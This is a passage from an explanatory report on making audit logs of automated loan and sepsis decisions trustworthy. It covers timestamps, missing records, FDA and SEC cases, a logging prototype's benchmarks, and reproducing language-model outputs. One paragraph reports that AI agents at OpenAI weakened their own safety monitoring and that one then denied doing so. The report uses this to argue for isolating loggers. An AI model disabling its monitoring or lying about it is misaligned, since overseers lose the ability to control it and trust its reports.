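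An investigator can be sure of the order only if the recorded times differ by more than the two permitted errors combined, which is 100 milliseconds here. With a limit of 100 microseconds, the combined error would be at most 0.2 milliseconds, and the records would show the true order. Adams and colleagues apply the same test to tokens. The IETF's *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, so two tokens that only just meet it must be more than two seconds apart for their order to be certain. The test isn't needed for tokens from the same authority if it guarantees that it issues them in order.

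A hash chain can establish a sequence without accurate clocks. If the broker's record of its own order included the hash of the customer's order, the broker's record must have been written later, whatever the timestamps showed. This would require the two servers to share a chain or regularly include each other's hashes. Bayer and colleagues recommend simple linear linking where the exact sequence of entries matters.

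Clock errors can mislead investigators in a hospital too. Suppose a blood result is ready at 15:02, but the laboratory machine's clock is three minutes slow and records 14:59. It would then look as though the result was available for the 15:00 sepsis score but was not used.

### Will the proof last ten years?

Signatures and hashes become less reliable with age, because certificates expire, thieves copy keys, and mathematicians find flaws in algorithms. Haber and Stornetta observe that this matters more for timestamps than for, say, electronic payments. Payments already made stay valid even if someone later breaks the algorithm that protected them. But once someone breaks a hash function used for timestamps, every earlier timestamp that relied on it is open to question, because a forger could now produce one that looks just as old.

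The remedy is to stamp the evidence again with a stronger method before the old one fails. The new stamp shows that the old one already existed when only the legitimate authority could have made it. The new stamp has to cover the document as well as the old certificate. Otherwise, someone who could find a different document with the same old hash could attach the renewed certificate to it. Haber and Stornetta thought in 1991 that stamping the old certificate again was enough, but corrected this with Bayer a year later.

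*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) turned this idea into a standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. The standard has two kinds of renewal.

| Renewal | When the archive needs it | What the archive stamps again |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp renewal | The authority's certificate is about to expire, or its signature algorithm is weakening | The old timestamps only |
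| Hash-tree renewal | The hash algorithm used on the records is weakening | Every record, together with its old timestamps |

Timestamp renewal takes little work because one new token can cover a Merkle tree of old ones and nobody has to open the archived records. Hash-tree renewal requires the bank to read every loan file in the archive and hash it with a newer algorithm. A bank that had kept only the hash of a payslip couldn't rehash the payslip.

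Over ten years, a bank should expect to renew its timestamps at least once and might never have to rehash its records. But someone has to follow the news about each algorithm and act before it is broken. The standard leaves this to the archive or the owner of the data. A renewal made after an algorithm is broken proves little, since by then a forger could have made the old timestamp.

Quantum computers are the best-known long-term threat to signatures. A large enough one could derive the secret keys behind the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most systems use today. Hashes such as SHA-256 should hold up much better. In 2024 NIST published standards for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist such a machine. One of them, SLH-DSA, depends only on hash functions.

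A new scheme can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers there used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use.

More worryingly, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and report that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

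The companies named no algorithm and didn't specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, hashes or encryption, so nobody can conclude from the statement that a particular kind of log or timestamp is broken. But the statement does make it harder to judge when to renew timestamps. The companies note that the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, and they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. If a signature algorithm turned out to be affected, an archive would want to show that it had renewed its timestamps before anyone could exploit the flaw, and it might not know when that was.

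Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also urged them to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another. Banks and hospitals don't generally run such systems, but the advice suits their archives. An operator that keeps records for ten years could renew its timestamps now, using an authority that signs with a post-quantum standard, instead of waiting to learn which algorithms are weak. It could also publish its top hash in a newspaper. The bounds that linking puts on a record's date don't depend on signatures, so this evidence would hold even if every signature in the archive failed, as long as the hash function remained sound.

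## How can anyone know that nothing was left out?

Hashes, checkpoints and timestamps protect a record only once it has entered the log. Suppose a bank refuses three mortgages and logs all three. A second bank refuses the same three applicants and one more, but never writes a record for the fourth. The two logs contain the same records and therefore have the same hashes, so any check that accepts the first log will also accept the second. A better hash function wouldn't help, because a hash depends only on its input. An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to find the fourth refusal.

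A witness's checkpoint can expose the deletion of a logged refusal, but no checkpoint ever covers a record that the bank didn't write.

### Decisions that bypass the logger

Software usually logs a decision because a programmer put a logging instruction where the program calls the model. Any other code that calls the model needs its own instruction. For example, a bank's website might log every decision while an overnight job that handles applications from mortgage brokers calls the same model and logs nothing. The omission can go on for years without anyone intending it.

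Some operators log only a sample of decisions to save storage. A random 1% is enough to estimate the refusal rate, but it is of little use in a dispute, because any given applicant's record has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. If a bank wrongly refused 40 people, there is a 67% chance (0.99^40) that the sample includes none of them.

Choosing records by their result is worse, because it biases the log. If a hospital stores only the sepsis scores that triggered an alert, an investigator can count the false alerts but can't find the patients the model missed from the log.

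Drug makers have kept records selectively in this way. ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter on missing Audit Trails and Raw Data Review* describes a plant where operators tested filters for leaks but recorded and printed only the passing tests. An inspector watched them do this on several days. At Fareva Amboise, a French manufacturer, readings in the cleanest production area repeatedly exceeded the limits. ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion* reports that staff retested and kept only the confirming results, and that the company couldn't produce the original printouts.

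A company's written procedures can require the omission. The FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to an Illinois drug maker, quotes a laboratory procedure that called for a "trial injection" before each series of tests and excluded the result from the raw data. In one case an analyst used a sample of the product for the trial, and the result fell outside the permitted range. The analyst later ran the test again from another position in the machine, got a passing result and reported only that one. The laboratory notebook had no record of anyone preparing the samples that failed. Ava replied that the trials were meant to check the equipment's condition. The FDA rejected this, partly because a laboratory must keep and review all data from product samples, and noted that the firm generally reported trial results when they were favourable.

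### Trails that someone switched off

*Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2015), an FDA warning letter to a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, describes a case in which an audit trail was disabled. On 6 February 2014, someone at the plant switched off the audit trail on an instrument that measures a drug's strength and impurities. An analyst then did 80 sample runs on the instrument, and the laboratory deleted the results and threw away the supporting data. On 8 February, someone switched the trail back on, the laboratory repeated the tests, and the company sent the new results to the FDA.

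The analyst told inspectors that a former employee had disabled the trail. The company assumed that an equipment fault had invalidated the first results, but it had destroyed the records that could have confirmed this. Even a flawless trail for 8 February would have contained no sign of the earlier 80 injections.

In September 2015 the FDA also put the plant on an import alert, which allows the agency to refuse the plant's products at the US border. It warned that turning on audit trails and adding passwords would not be enough to fix the problem. The warning was fair, since the plant already had an audit trail and its staff had found a way around it.

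RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturer* reports that Zhuhai United Laboratories also disabled an audit trail on at least two days in August 2017. The audit trail was on a system that monitors airborne particles in sterile production areas.

An operator can also lose a trail through a supplier. The FDA's letter *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024) describes a clinical trial whose sponsor used an outside company's web-based system to record patients' test results. On 27 March 2024, two days after the FDA announced an inspection of one trial site, a vendor deleted one set of test data for all 47 participants, along with the audit trails. The sponsor replied that the vendor had acted without consulting it, and that all but 11 tests had been recovered from a backup. The letter doesn't establish why the vendor deleted the data. The FDA still objected that it couldn't verify the results without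 the electronic data and the trails. A copy of the trail in a system that the vendor couldn't reach would at least have preserved the history.

Another reason to keep the log out of reach of the system it records is that some AI systems can change software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An operator should therefore run the logger on a separate machine and give the decision system no permission to change or stop it.

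The logger should also write a "heartbeat" record every minute or so, even when there are no decisions to log. Otherwise, a disabled logger looks the same as a quiet day. At Ava, the audit trail for an instrument that identifies chemicals showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025. Inspectors knew the trail was incomplete only because staff had recorded tests on that instrument in a separate daily log. An analyst told them the system often crashed, which may fully explain the gap. Heartbeats would have shown when the trail stopped, though not whether a crash or a person stopped it.

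### Messages on personal phones

Staff can also do their work where the log doesn't record it. US brokers have to keep their business communications, but many of their employees discussed business on messaging apps and personal phones that the firms didn't archive. Regulators call these messages "off-channel communications". A firm could store every email on WORM disks and still have no record of them.

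Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms in these cases and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, according to agency figures in BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues*. More than $600 million of this came in the 2024 fiscal year. In August 2024, 26 firms agreed to pay about $390 million, and CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports that investigators found that supervisors and senior managers responsible for enforcing the policy had also used unarchived messages.

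In January 2025 another nine investment advisers and three brokers settled for more than $63 million. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested that the change of administration might end the campaign. In April 2026 the SEC (2026) counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year. It called the cases a misallocation of resources and said they had identified no direct harm to investors.

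The lack of identified harm is weak support for the argument that $2.3 billion was too much for record-keeping failures, though the argument itself is reasonable. If a broker misled a client by text message and the firm kept no copy, investigators would have trouble finding the harm. The client may still have the message, but investigators have to know whom to ask. The SEC under its previous leadership had similarly said that unarchived messages obstruct investigations.

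The log of an automated decision can omit something that influenced the outcome. For example, a loan officer might ask a chatbot on her own phone whether to overturn a refusal. The bank's log would contain her name, her reason, and the original and final decisions, but nothing about the chatbot.

### The gap between the answer and the disk

A system can also lose records even when nobody bypasses or disables anything. When a program saves a record, the operating system usually holds it in memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the program releases its decision and the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the applicant may have a refusal that the bank has no record of.

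Beshane points out that no background task or cryptographic proof can close this gap. Either the answer waits for the disk, or there is a period in which the decision is out and the only evidence of it is in memory. Beshane's receipt-issuing prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (August 2026), makes the choice explicit. It checks each request to an AI system against a written policy and logs the outcome in one of three modes:

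- *Buffered*: the prototype hands the record to the operating system and returns immediately, with a receipt that marks the record as not yet durable.
- *Data sync*: it waits until the operating system reports that the record's contents are on disk.
- *Full sync*: it also waits for details of the file that nobody needs in order to read the record, such as the modification time.

The experiment compared these modes with a fourth condition, in which the software checked the policy but kept no record. Beshane ran each condition with one, four and eight threads (streams of work that a computer handles in parallel) and with prompts of 128, 2,048 and 16,384 bytes. Each of the 36 combinations ran 20 times in random order, with 1,000 measured requests each time after 200 to warm up. All 720 runs took place on one Apple M4 Pro computer. These are the results for four threads and 2,048-byte prompts:

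| Mode | Median delay | Delay that 99% of requests stayed within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check, no record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Creating, hashing and signing a record takes far longer than the policy check, but waiting for the disk takes much longer than either and cut throughput by a factor of roughly 112. The wait ensures that a power cut can't erase a record once the caller has a durable receipt for it. In buffered mode at full speed, a power cut could erase about 27,000 records if the computer held just one second's worth in memory.

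With synchronised writing, the prototype handled about 243 requests a second whether it used one, four or eight threads, while the median delay rose from 4 milliseconds to 16 and then 32. The prototype writes one record at a time to keep the records in strict order. Each write takes about 4 milliseconds, so with four threads each request waits for three others. Databases often avoid this delay by writing a group of waiting records to disk together. Doing so would raise the prototype's rate without releasing any answer before its record is on disk, so 243 requests a second is a cautious estimate of what an operator could achieve.

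Beshane also measured the prototype's restart, which took just under a second to open, check and sort 100,000 records. If the last record is incomplete, the prototype discards it, because a crash could have interrupted the write. It will not open a log with damage or a missing number anywhere else.

The speeds may be different at a bank, because the test used one simple policy on one machine and disks vary widely. The guarantee also depends on the disk having actually stored the data when it reports that it has. A single disk can fail, so an operator would still need a copy elsewhere.

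### What the receipt proves

The receipt contains the request's identifier and hash, the record's hash and sequence number, and whether the prototype waited for the record to be written to disk. If the refused applicant gets a receipt with her letter, her lawyer can ask the bank for the matching record and an inclusion proof. If the bank can't supply them, the receipt is evidence that its system once made a record that has since disappeared. The lawyer must check the receipt with a public key from an independent source, because otherwise anyone could have made it.

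A receipt proves nothing about whether the model ran correctly, and the prototype takes the caller's word for the model's identity, the user's identity and the time. Besides split views and restored old copies of the log, Beshane excludes several ways in which a log can be incomplete:

- If a request reaches the model by a route that avoids the prototype, there is no record and no receipt.
- The operator can drop records that it hasn't yet sealed into a signed Merkle tree. Only someone who kept a receipt would be able to tell.
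- Someone with full control of the computer can replace the software, keys and log together.

The first exclusion is the most serious for completeness. The overnight job that bypasses the bank's logger would bypass this one as well.

### Numbers, receipts and gates

Consecutive numbering is the protection that takes the least effort. If the log goes from record 88,212 to record 88,214, an auditor knows to ask about 88,213. In many databases, a gap can be harmless, because the software reserves a number for an operation and then cancels the operation. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 avoids such gaps. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of moving on to the next number, so a gap always means that something has gone wrong. The drawback is that a full disk can halt every decision.

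An auditor can't use the log's own numbers to detect a decision that was never numbered. Nor can the auditor tell that the most recent records are missing without knowing where the sequence should end. Numbers assigned before the decision are more useful. The bank's website numbered the mortgage application 4417 when the applicant submitted it, before anyone knew the result. If the log has decisions for 4416 and 4418 but not 4417, the bank has to show that the applicant withdrew or is still waiting.

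Receipts give some of the evidence to people with a reason to use it. Few applicants will check their receipts, but even a few may be enough to expose missing records. Suppose the bank drops the records of 40 refusals, and each applicant independently has a 5% chance of checking her receipt against the log. The chance that at least one of them finds her record missing is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If the bank drops only one record, the chance is 5%. Receipts are therefore a good way to expose a pattern of omissions, but they do little to protect an individual applicant who doesn't check. A dishonest bank could also withhold receipts for the decisions it wants to hide, so applicants need to know that they should get one.

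Receipts work less well in hospitals, because a patient with sepsis is too ill to collect them and a score arrives every 15 minutes. The hospital could send them automatically to an independent body, which would do much the same job as a witness.

A gate is stricter. The software that prints refusal letters could reject any letter without a durable receipt for that application. A missing record would then hold up the letter, and staff would notice within days, whereas a gap in a log can go unseen until there is a lawsuit. The gate would also catch the overnight job if its letters went through the same software, but it wouldn't catch a loan officer who refused someone over the phone.

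A system can hold back each decision until its record has been logged. A lender can tolerate the resulting delays, because a refusal letter can go out the next morning. A hospital should still show a sepsis alert when the log is down or timestamping fails. It can keep a temporary record on another machine and add it to the log later. Holding back outputs also does not protect the records of decisions not to act. When a score stays below the alert threshold, the software has no alert to hold back, so the hospital could lose the record without any interruption to reveal the loss.

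### Counting from outside

Reconciliation means comparing the log with a count made for another purpose. The FDA's inspectors did this at Zhejiang Hisun, on a different instrument from the one with the disabled trail. The company had used results from 44 injections to decide whether to release several batches, but the instrument's audit trail listed 61. Analysts had deleted the other 17 from the reported results, and an inspector found them in a backup folder. The company replied that these were training runs, but the FDA held that a laboratory must keep all its original data whatever the reason for the test. The comparison worked because nobody had switched off the trail on that instrument.

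A bank could check its refusals in a similar way. Suppose it began March with 110 undecided mortgage applications and received 4,210 more. Applicants withdrew 130, and 95 were still undecided at the end of the month, so the bank must have decided 110 + 4,210 − 130 − 95 = 4,095. An outside company prints and posts the bank's decision letters and bills the bank for each one.

| Source for March | Approvals | Refusals | Total |
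|---|---|---|---|
| Application system | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | 4,095 |
| Printing company's bill | 2,611 | 1,484 | 4,095 |
| Decision log | 2,611 | 1,444 | 4,055 |
| Missing from the log | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The log seems to be short by 40 refusals. But totals can hide errors that cancel out, so the auditor matches the letters to the records by application number. This reveals 43 letters without a record. The log also contains three refusals twice, because the software tried again after a slow response and wrote a second record each time. The 1,444 records therefore cover only 1,441 applicants, and 1,441 + 43 = 1,484, the number of letters. (RuntimeGuard-AI V2 prevents such duplicates by returning the original decision and receipt when the same request arrives again.)

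Of the 43 missing records, 41 are for applications from mortgage brokers, which the overnight job sent straight to the model. The other two date from the last seconds before a power cut. The bank can fix the first problem by routing the job through the logger, and the second by waiting for the disk to confirm each write. It can't recreate the missing records with any certainty, because the refusal letters show that the bank turned these people down but don't include the risk estimate or the model version.

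Payment records help count approved loans, because the borrower's account also shows the money arriving, but a refusal produces no payment. A count of letters misses applicants whom the bank refused by phone. The credit bureau's bill might include them, because the bank would normally have ordered a report before deciding. It would also include people who later withdrew, so the auditor would have to match names here too. Counts from the printer and the bureau are better evidence than counts from the application system, which the bank controls. The bank could still keep people out of all three counts by turning them away before creating an application or ordering a report.

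For the sepsis model, an auditor can work out how many scores the log should contain from the length of a patient's stay. At one score every 15 minutes, a patient who spends 48 hours on a monitored ward should have about 192. If the log contains 180, around three hours are missing, unless the hospital pauses scoring at certain times, such as during surgery. The length of stay comes from admission and bed records, which a different department usually keeps. If every patient on the ward has the same three-hour gap, an outage probably caused it. Gaps mainly in the files of patients who later developed sepsis would be more suspicious, because an outage would usually affect other patients too.

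## Can the same decision be produced again?

Even with a complete and witnessed log, the refused applicant's lawyer has only the bank's word that model 4.2 puts the client's risk of default at 8.7%. The lawyer can test this by asking the bank to run the decision again in front of an expert. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) defines a replay as a repeated execution under a stated configuration, followed by a comparison with the retained records. The bank can't run a replay if it can't state the configuration or has discarded part of it.

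A match between the replayed output and the recorded one shows that the recorded inputs and versions produce that output. It doesn't show that the inputs were accurate, because the replay uses the same stored values, including any errors.

### What the bank has to keep

| What must stay the same | In the loan decision | How a replay could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The file for model 4.2 | A retrained model gives another risk estimate |
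| Code | The programs that prepare the inputs and apply the rules | A later release counts overtime pay as income |
| Libraries | The exact version of each software package | An update changes how the code fills in missing values |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors | Long sums come out slightly different |
| Input values | Score 641, income $5,400, debts $2,450 | The database now holds newer values |
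| Thresholds and rules | Limits of 6% for risk and 43% for debts | The bank has since changed a limit |

Input values are easy to lose because most databases hold only the current ones. Suppose the applicant pays off a car loan in June and her monthly debts fall to $2,100. If the bank reruns her application in September from its live database, it will calculate a debt ratio of 39% and rule 15 will no longer match. The bank can't order the credit report of 3 March again either, so it needs to keep a copy. A hospital has the same problem when a laboratory's correction to a blood result overwrites the value that the sepsis model used at 15:00.

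Reproducing a language model's decision also requires the prompt (including any hidden instructions from the operator), the documents the software retrieved, and the sampling settings, which control how the model picks its words. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) found that even the order of the retrieved passages could vary between runs, so its test software sorts them by fixed rules. Settings that look minor can decide the result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested one model on the same 1,319 maths problems with different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

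The record must also contain the settings the software actually used. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero, the least random setting, for calls to Anthropic's models. But the software never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who replayed those calls from the log would have used the wrong temperature.

### Names that cannot be moved

"Model 4.2" is a label, and an engineer can reassign it to a different file. Khatchadourian warns that such aliases don't identify fixed weights, and one of the model names in his records ended in "latest". The hash of the model file is a safer identifier, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

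The bank can extend this to the whole configuration by listing the hashes of the weights, code, libraries and rules, then hashing the list. Each decision record needs only the list's hash. Michigan and Emory would have different configuration hashes for the same release of the sepsis model, because they tuned it differently.

A model registry connects these hashes to names that people use. For each version, it lists the file and its hash, the training data, the test results, who approved the version and when it was in service. Medical device makers need much the same information to show that an update stayed within a change control plan. The operator usually runs the registry and can edit it, so changes to it should go into the witnessed log too.

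The bank also needs an archive of the files themselves, and the archived model has to run. Old code often fails on a new operating system, so many firms store a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. It makes sense to test old images from time to time.

### A provenance graph of the loan

Hashes identify the parts of a decision, and provenance records how the parts fit together. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for this in 2013, known as PROV. It has three kinds of elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a number. An activity is something that happens and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. For the refused loan, part of the graph would look like this:

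```
refusal letter        --wasDerivedFrom-->     decision 4417
decision 4417         --wasGeneratedBy-->     rule check
rule check            --used-->               risk estimate (8.7%)
rule check            --used-->               rule 12 v3, rule 15 v1
rule check            --used-->               income, debts
risk estimate (8.7%)  --wasGeneratedBy-->     scoring run
scoring run           --used-->               model 4.2, credit report
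scoring run           --wasAssociatedWith-->  the bank
credit report         --wasAttributedTo-->    the credit bureau
```

The arrows point backwards in time, so an investigator can start from the letter and reach every source. If the credit bureau later admits that its report was wrong, the bank can follow the arrows in reverse to find every decision based on that report.

Solozobov calls PROV the closest existing specification to what he wanted, but lists several gaps. It has no fields for the quality of a decision or for a human override, and no standard way to express why someone chose a course of action. A PROV graph shows the scoring run as a single step, regardless of what happened inside the model. Programmers also have to add code at every step to produce the graph.

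AuditWeave, the logging library that Nakrani tested for tampering, combines a graph of this kind with a hash chain. It has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. An attestation records a person signing off on an earlier event. Each event record identifies its actor and links to the events it depends on. In the loan example, the credit report would be a source, the debt-ratio calculation a transformation, the risk estimate an inference and the refusal a decision. A reviewer who selects the refusal gets every event it depends on, directly or indirectly, in reading order, and the result of a check on the hash chain.

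On one core of a 2.8 GHz server processor, AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add the same kind of data to a plain list. That is 93 times slower, but five events would add about 0.1 milliseconds to a loan decision that takes 840 milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Tracing the last event in such a chain back to the first took 0.11 seconds.

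Insertions are the subtlest of the four kinds of tampering that Nakrani tried. A forged event can carry the correct hash of the event before it, but the genuine event that follows still carries the hash of its original predecessor, so the check fails there.

The programmer supplies the links in AuditWeave, so they are less reliable than the hash chain. If the code reads a payslip but doesn't list it as a source, the graph will omit the payslip and the chain will still pass verification. AuditWeave can also store only the hash of a confidential document, and a replay then needs a copy kept somewhere else.

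### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- `(1000 + 4) + 4`: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
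- `1000 + (4 + 4)`: the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals.

This rarely matters for a conventional model such as the bank's, because the differences appear many decimal places down. A risk of 8.7% stays well above the 6% limit. Only an applicant whose risk fell almost exactly on the limit could get a different answer.

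Language models are especially sensitive to rounding because they produce one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token with the highest probability, so in theory it should always give the same answer to the same question. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can change the answer. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

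The order of addition can change because other customers are using the same server. To save time, a server processes several requests together as a batch. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is.

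Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order partly to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this common explanation is largely wrong for language models, because the usual software gives identical results whenever it processes an identical batch. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU produced no differences. If random timing were the cause, no record could capture it, but an operator can at least log the batch size or use software whose results don't depend on it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the starting value for a random number generator, controls the random choice of tokens but doesn't remove the numerical differences.

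### What repeated runs have found

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

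The company then replaced the software's calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, another program for serving models. A bank making a few thousand mortgage decisions a month could easily accept that slowdown.

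Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing database queries, and summarising information for clients. They ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many of the 16 runs at temperature zero produced identical output, calculated from the percentages they reported.

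| Model | Filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

They conclude that only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are suitable for all regulated tasks, and that inconsistency in larger models comes from their architecture. The evidence is thin, because 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true match rate as low as 81%, and comparing five models from different makers doesn't isolate the effect of size. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model also became perfectly consistent after Thinking Machines Lab changed the software used to run it.

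Small models can also be inconsistent when the hardware or batch size changes. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With the 16-bit numbers that most operators use, one model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The 32-bit format needs more memory, so the group also built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

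Verma (2026) measured the effects of other settings that belong in the record. Switching between two software packages for attention, a step in the model's calculation, changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers in three families of models. Reusing stored work from earlier prompts, which servers do to save time, changed 30% to 52%. Repeating a run without switching packages changed under 1%. An auditor needs such figures to interpret a failed replay. A different text is to be expected if the bank has changed its attention software since March, but it needs an explanation if the bank has changed nothing and reruns the same batch.

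Answers can differ in wording and still give the same result. In Verma's test of one model with a generous length limit, the wording differed between the two packages for 55% of answers, but their accuracy was 90.2% and 92.6%.

The reverse problem arises with AI agents, which can reach the same decision by different routes. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In a case involving a negative share price, the agent quarantined the record in all three trials but referred it to a human only in the first.

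*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found the same pattern. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases in July 2026. In the 570 runs with usable records, decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, with their inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes with slightly different wording across the three runs. One search found nothing, and the other two found a summary of 50 similar cases. All three runs ended in the same decision, so a bank that compared only the decisions would not see that one of them rested on less evidence.

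The number of replays also matters. If a system gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest, three replays will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. An operator that reports that all its replays agreed should therefore report how many it ran.

### When the vendor changes the model

An operator that rents a language model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it can't archive them. The provider controls everything that happens between the prompt and the answer. Drapeau warns that a vendor can change a hosted model without a drug factory noticing, and the same is true for a bank. In his July 2026 tests, Khatchadourian checked that each successful response carried the model name he had requested, but he points out that identical settings don't prove the provider's calculations are identical.

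Khatchadourian and Franco mention two cases from 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that a fault in its sampling software had made Claude produce random anomalies, but only at certain batch sizes. Once a provider fixes such a fault, customers can no longer reproduce the decisions it affected. In November, Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, a hosted service. Gemma's weights are public, so a firm that had downloaded them could still replay its decisions. When a provider withdraws a closed model, customers can't replay decisions unless the provider agrees to keep the old version.

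Providers can also change a model's numerical precision to cut costs. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a method that makes outputs at different precisions more similar. The method adds less than 4% extra delay in small batches, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs will match.

A bank that wants to be able to replay a language model's decisions is better off storing and running an open-weight model itself. If it rents a model, its contract should require a dated version name, notice before any change, and access to the old version for as long as the bank must keep its loan files.

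### How close a replay has to be

In a *bit-for-bit replay*, every digit of the output matches the original. This is a realistic aim for the bank's default model and for the static models that the draft Annex 22 would allow in drug factories. It requires everything in the first table above, but it leaves no room to argue about what counts as a match.

In a *replay within a tolerance*, the new output has to be close enough to the original. The bank might accept any risk estimate between 8.6% and 8.8%, provided the result is still a refusal. It should choose the tolerance before the rerun and must not let it hide a change in the decision. Khatchadourian and Franco allow numbers to differ by 5%, in line with what auditors treat as material. That would be too generous for a debt ratio. Suppose the first run gave 44% and the second 42%. The difference is under 5%, but if the limit is 43%, the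 bank's rule would apply in the first run and not in the second.

*Keeping the original output* requires no rerun, and an operator should do it even when it can replay the decision. Suppose a language model writes the bank's refusal letters, and the bank saves space by storing only the prompt and the model version. If the model can produce 80 different letters from the same prompt, a replay can't show which one the applicant received. If the bank also stores the letter, it can use a replay to test it.

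Software engineers also replay decisions to find faults, and a rough match may be enough for that purpose. In a dispute, the two sides need to agree how closely the result must match the original before anyone reruns the model.

### Did that model really run?

The bank's record of the refusal contains the hash of model 4.2, which identifies the model's file but doesn't show that the bank used it for this decision. The logger may have copied the hash from a settings file. In that case, it would have written the same hash even if the bank had run an older or cheaper model, and every check on the log would still pass.

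If an auditor reruns 500 randomly chosen loan applications on the archived model and gets every recorded risk estimate to the last digit, a different model is very unlikely to have produced them. This test doesn't work when the same input can give different outputs or when the auditor can't get the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that a provider may serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says that customers of closed models also can't check the hidden prompt or how much reasoning the model was allowed.

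Hardware attestation offers one solution. Some processors have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. In outline, it could work like this for the loan:

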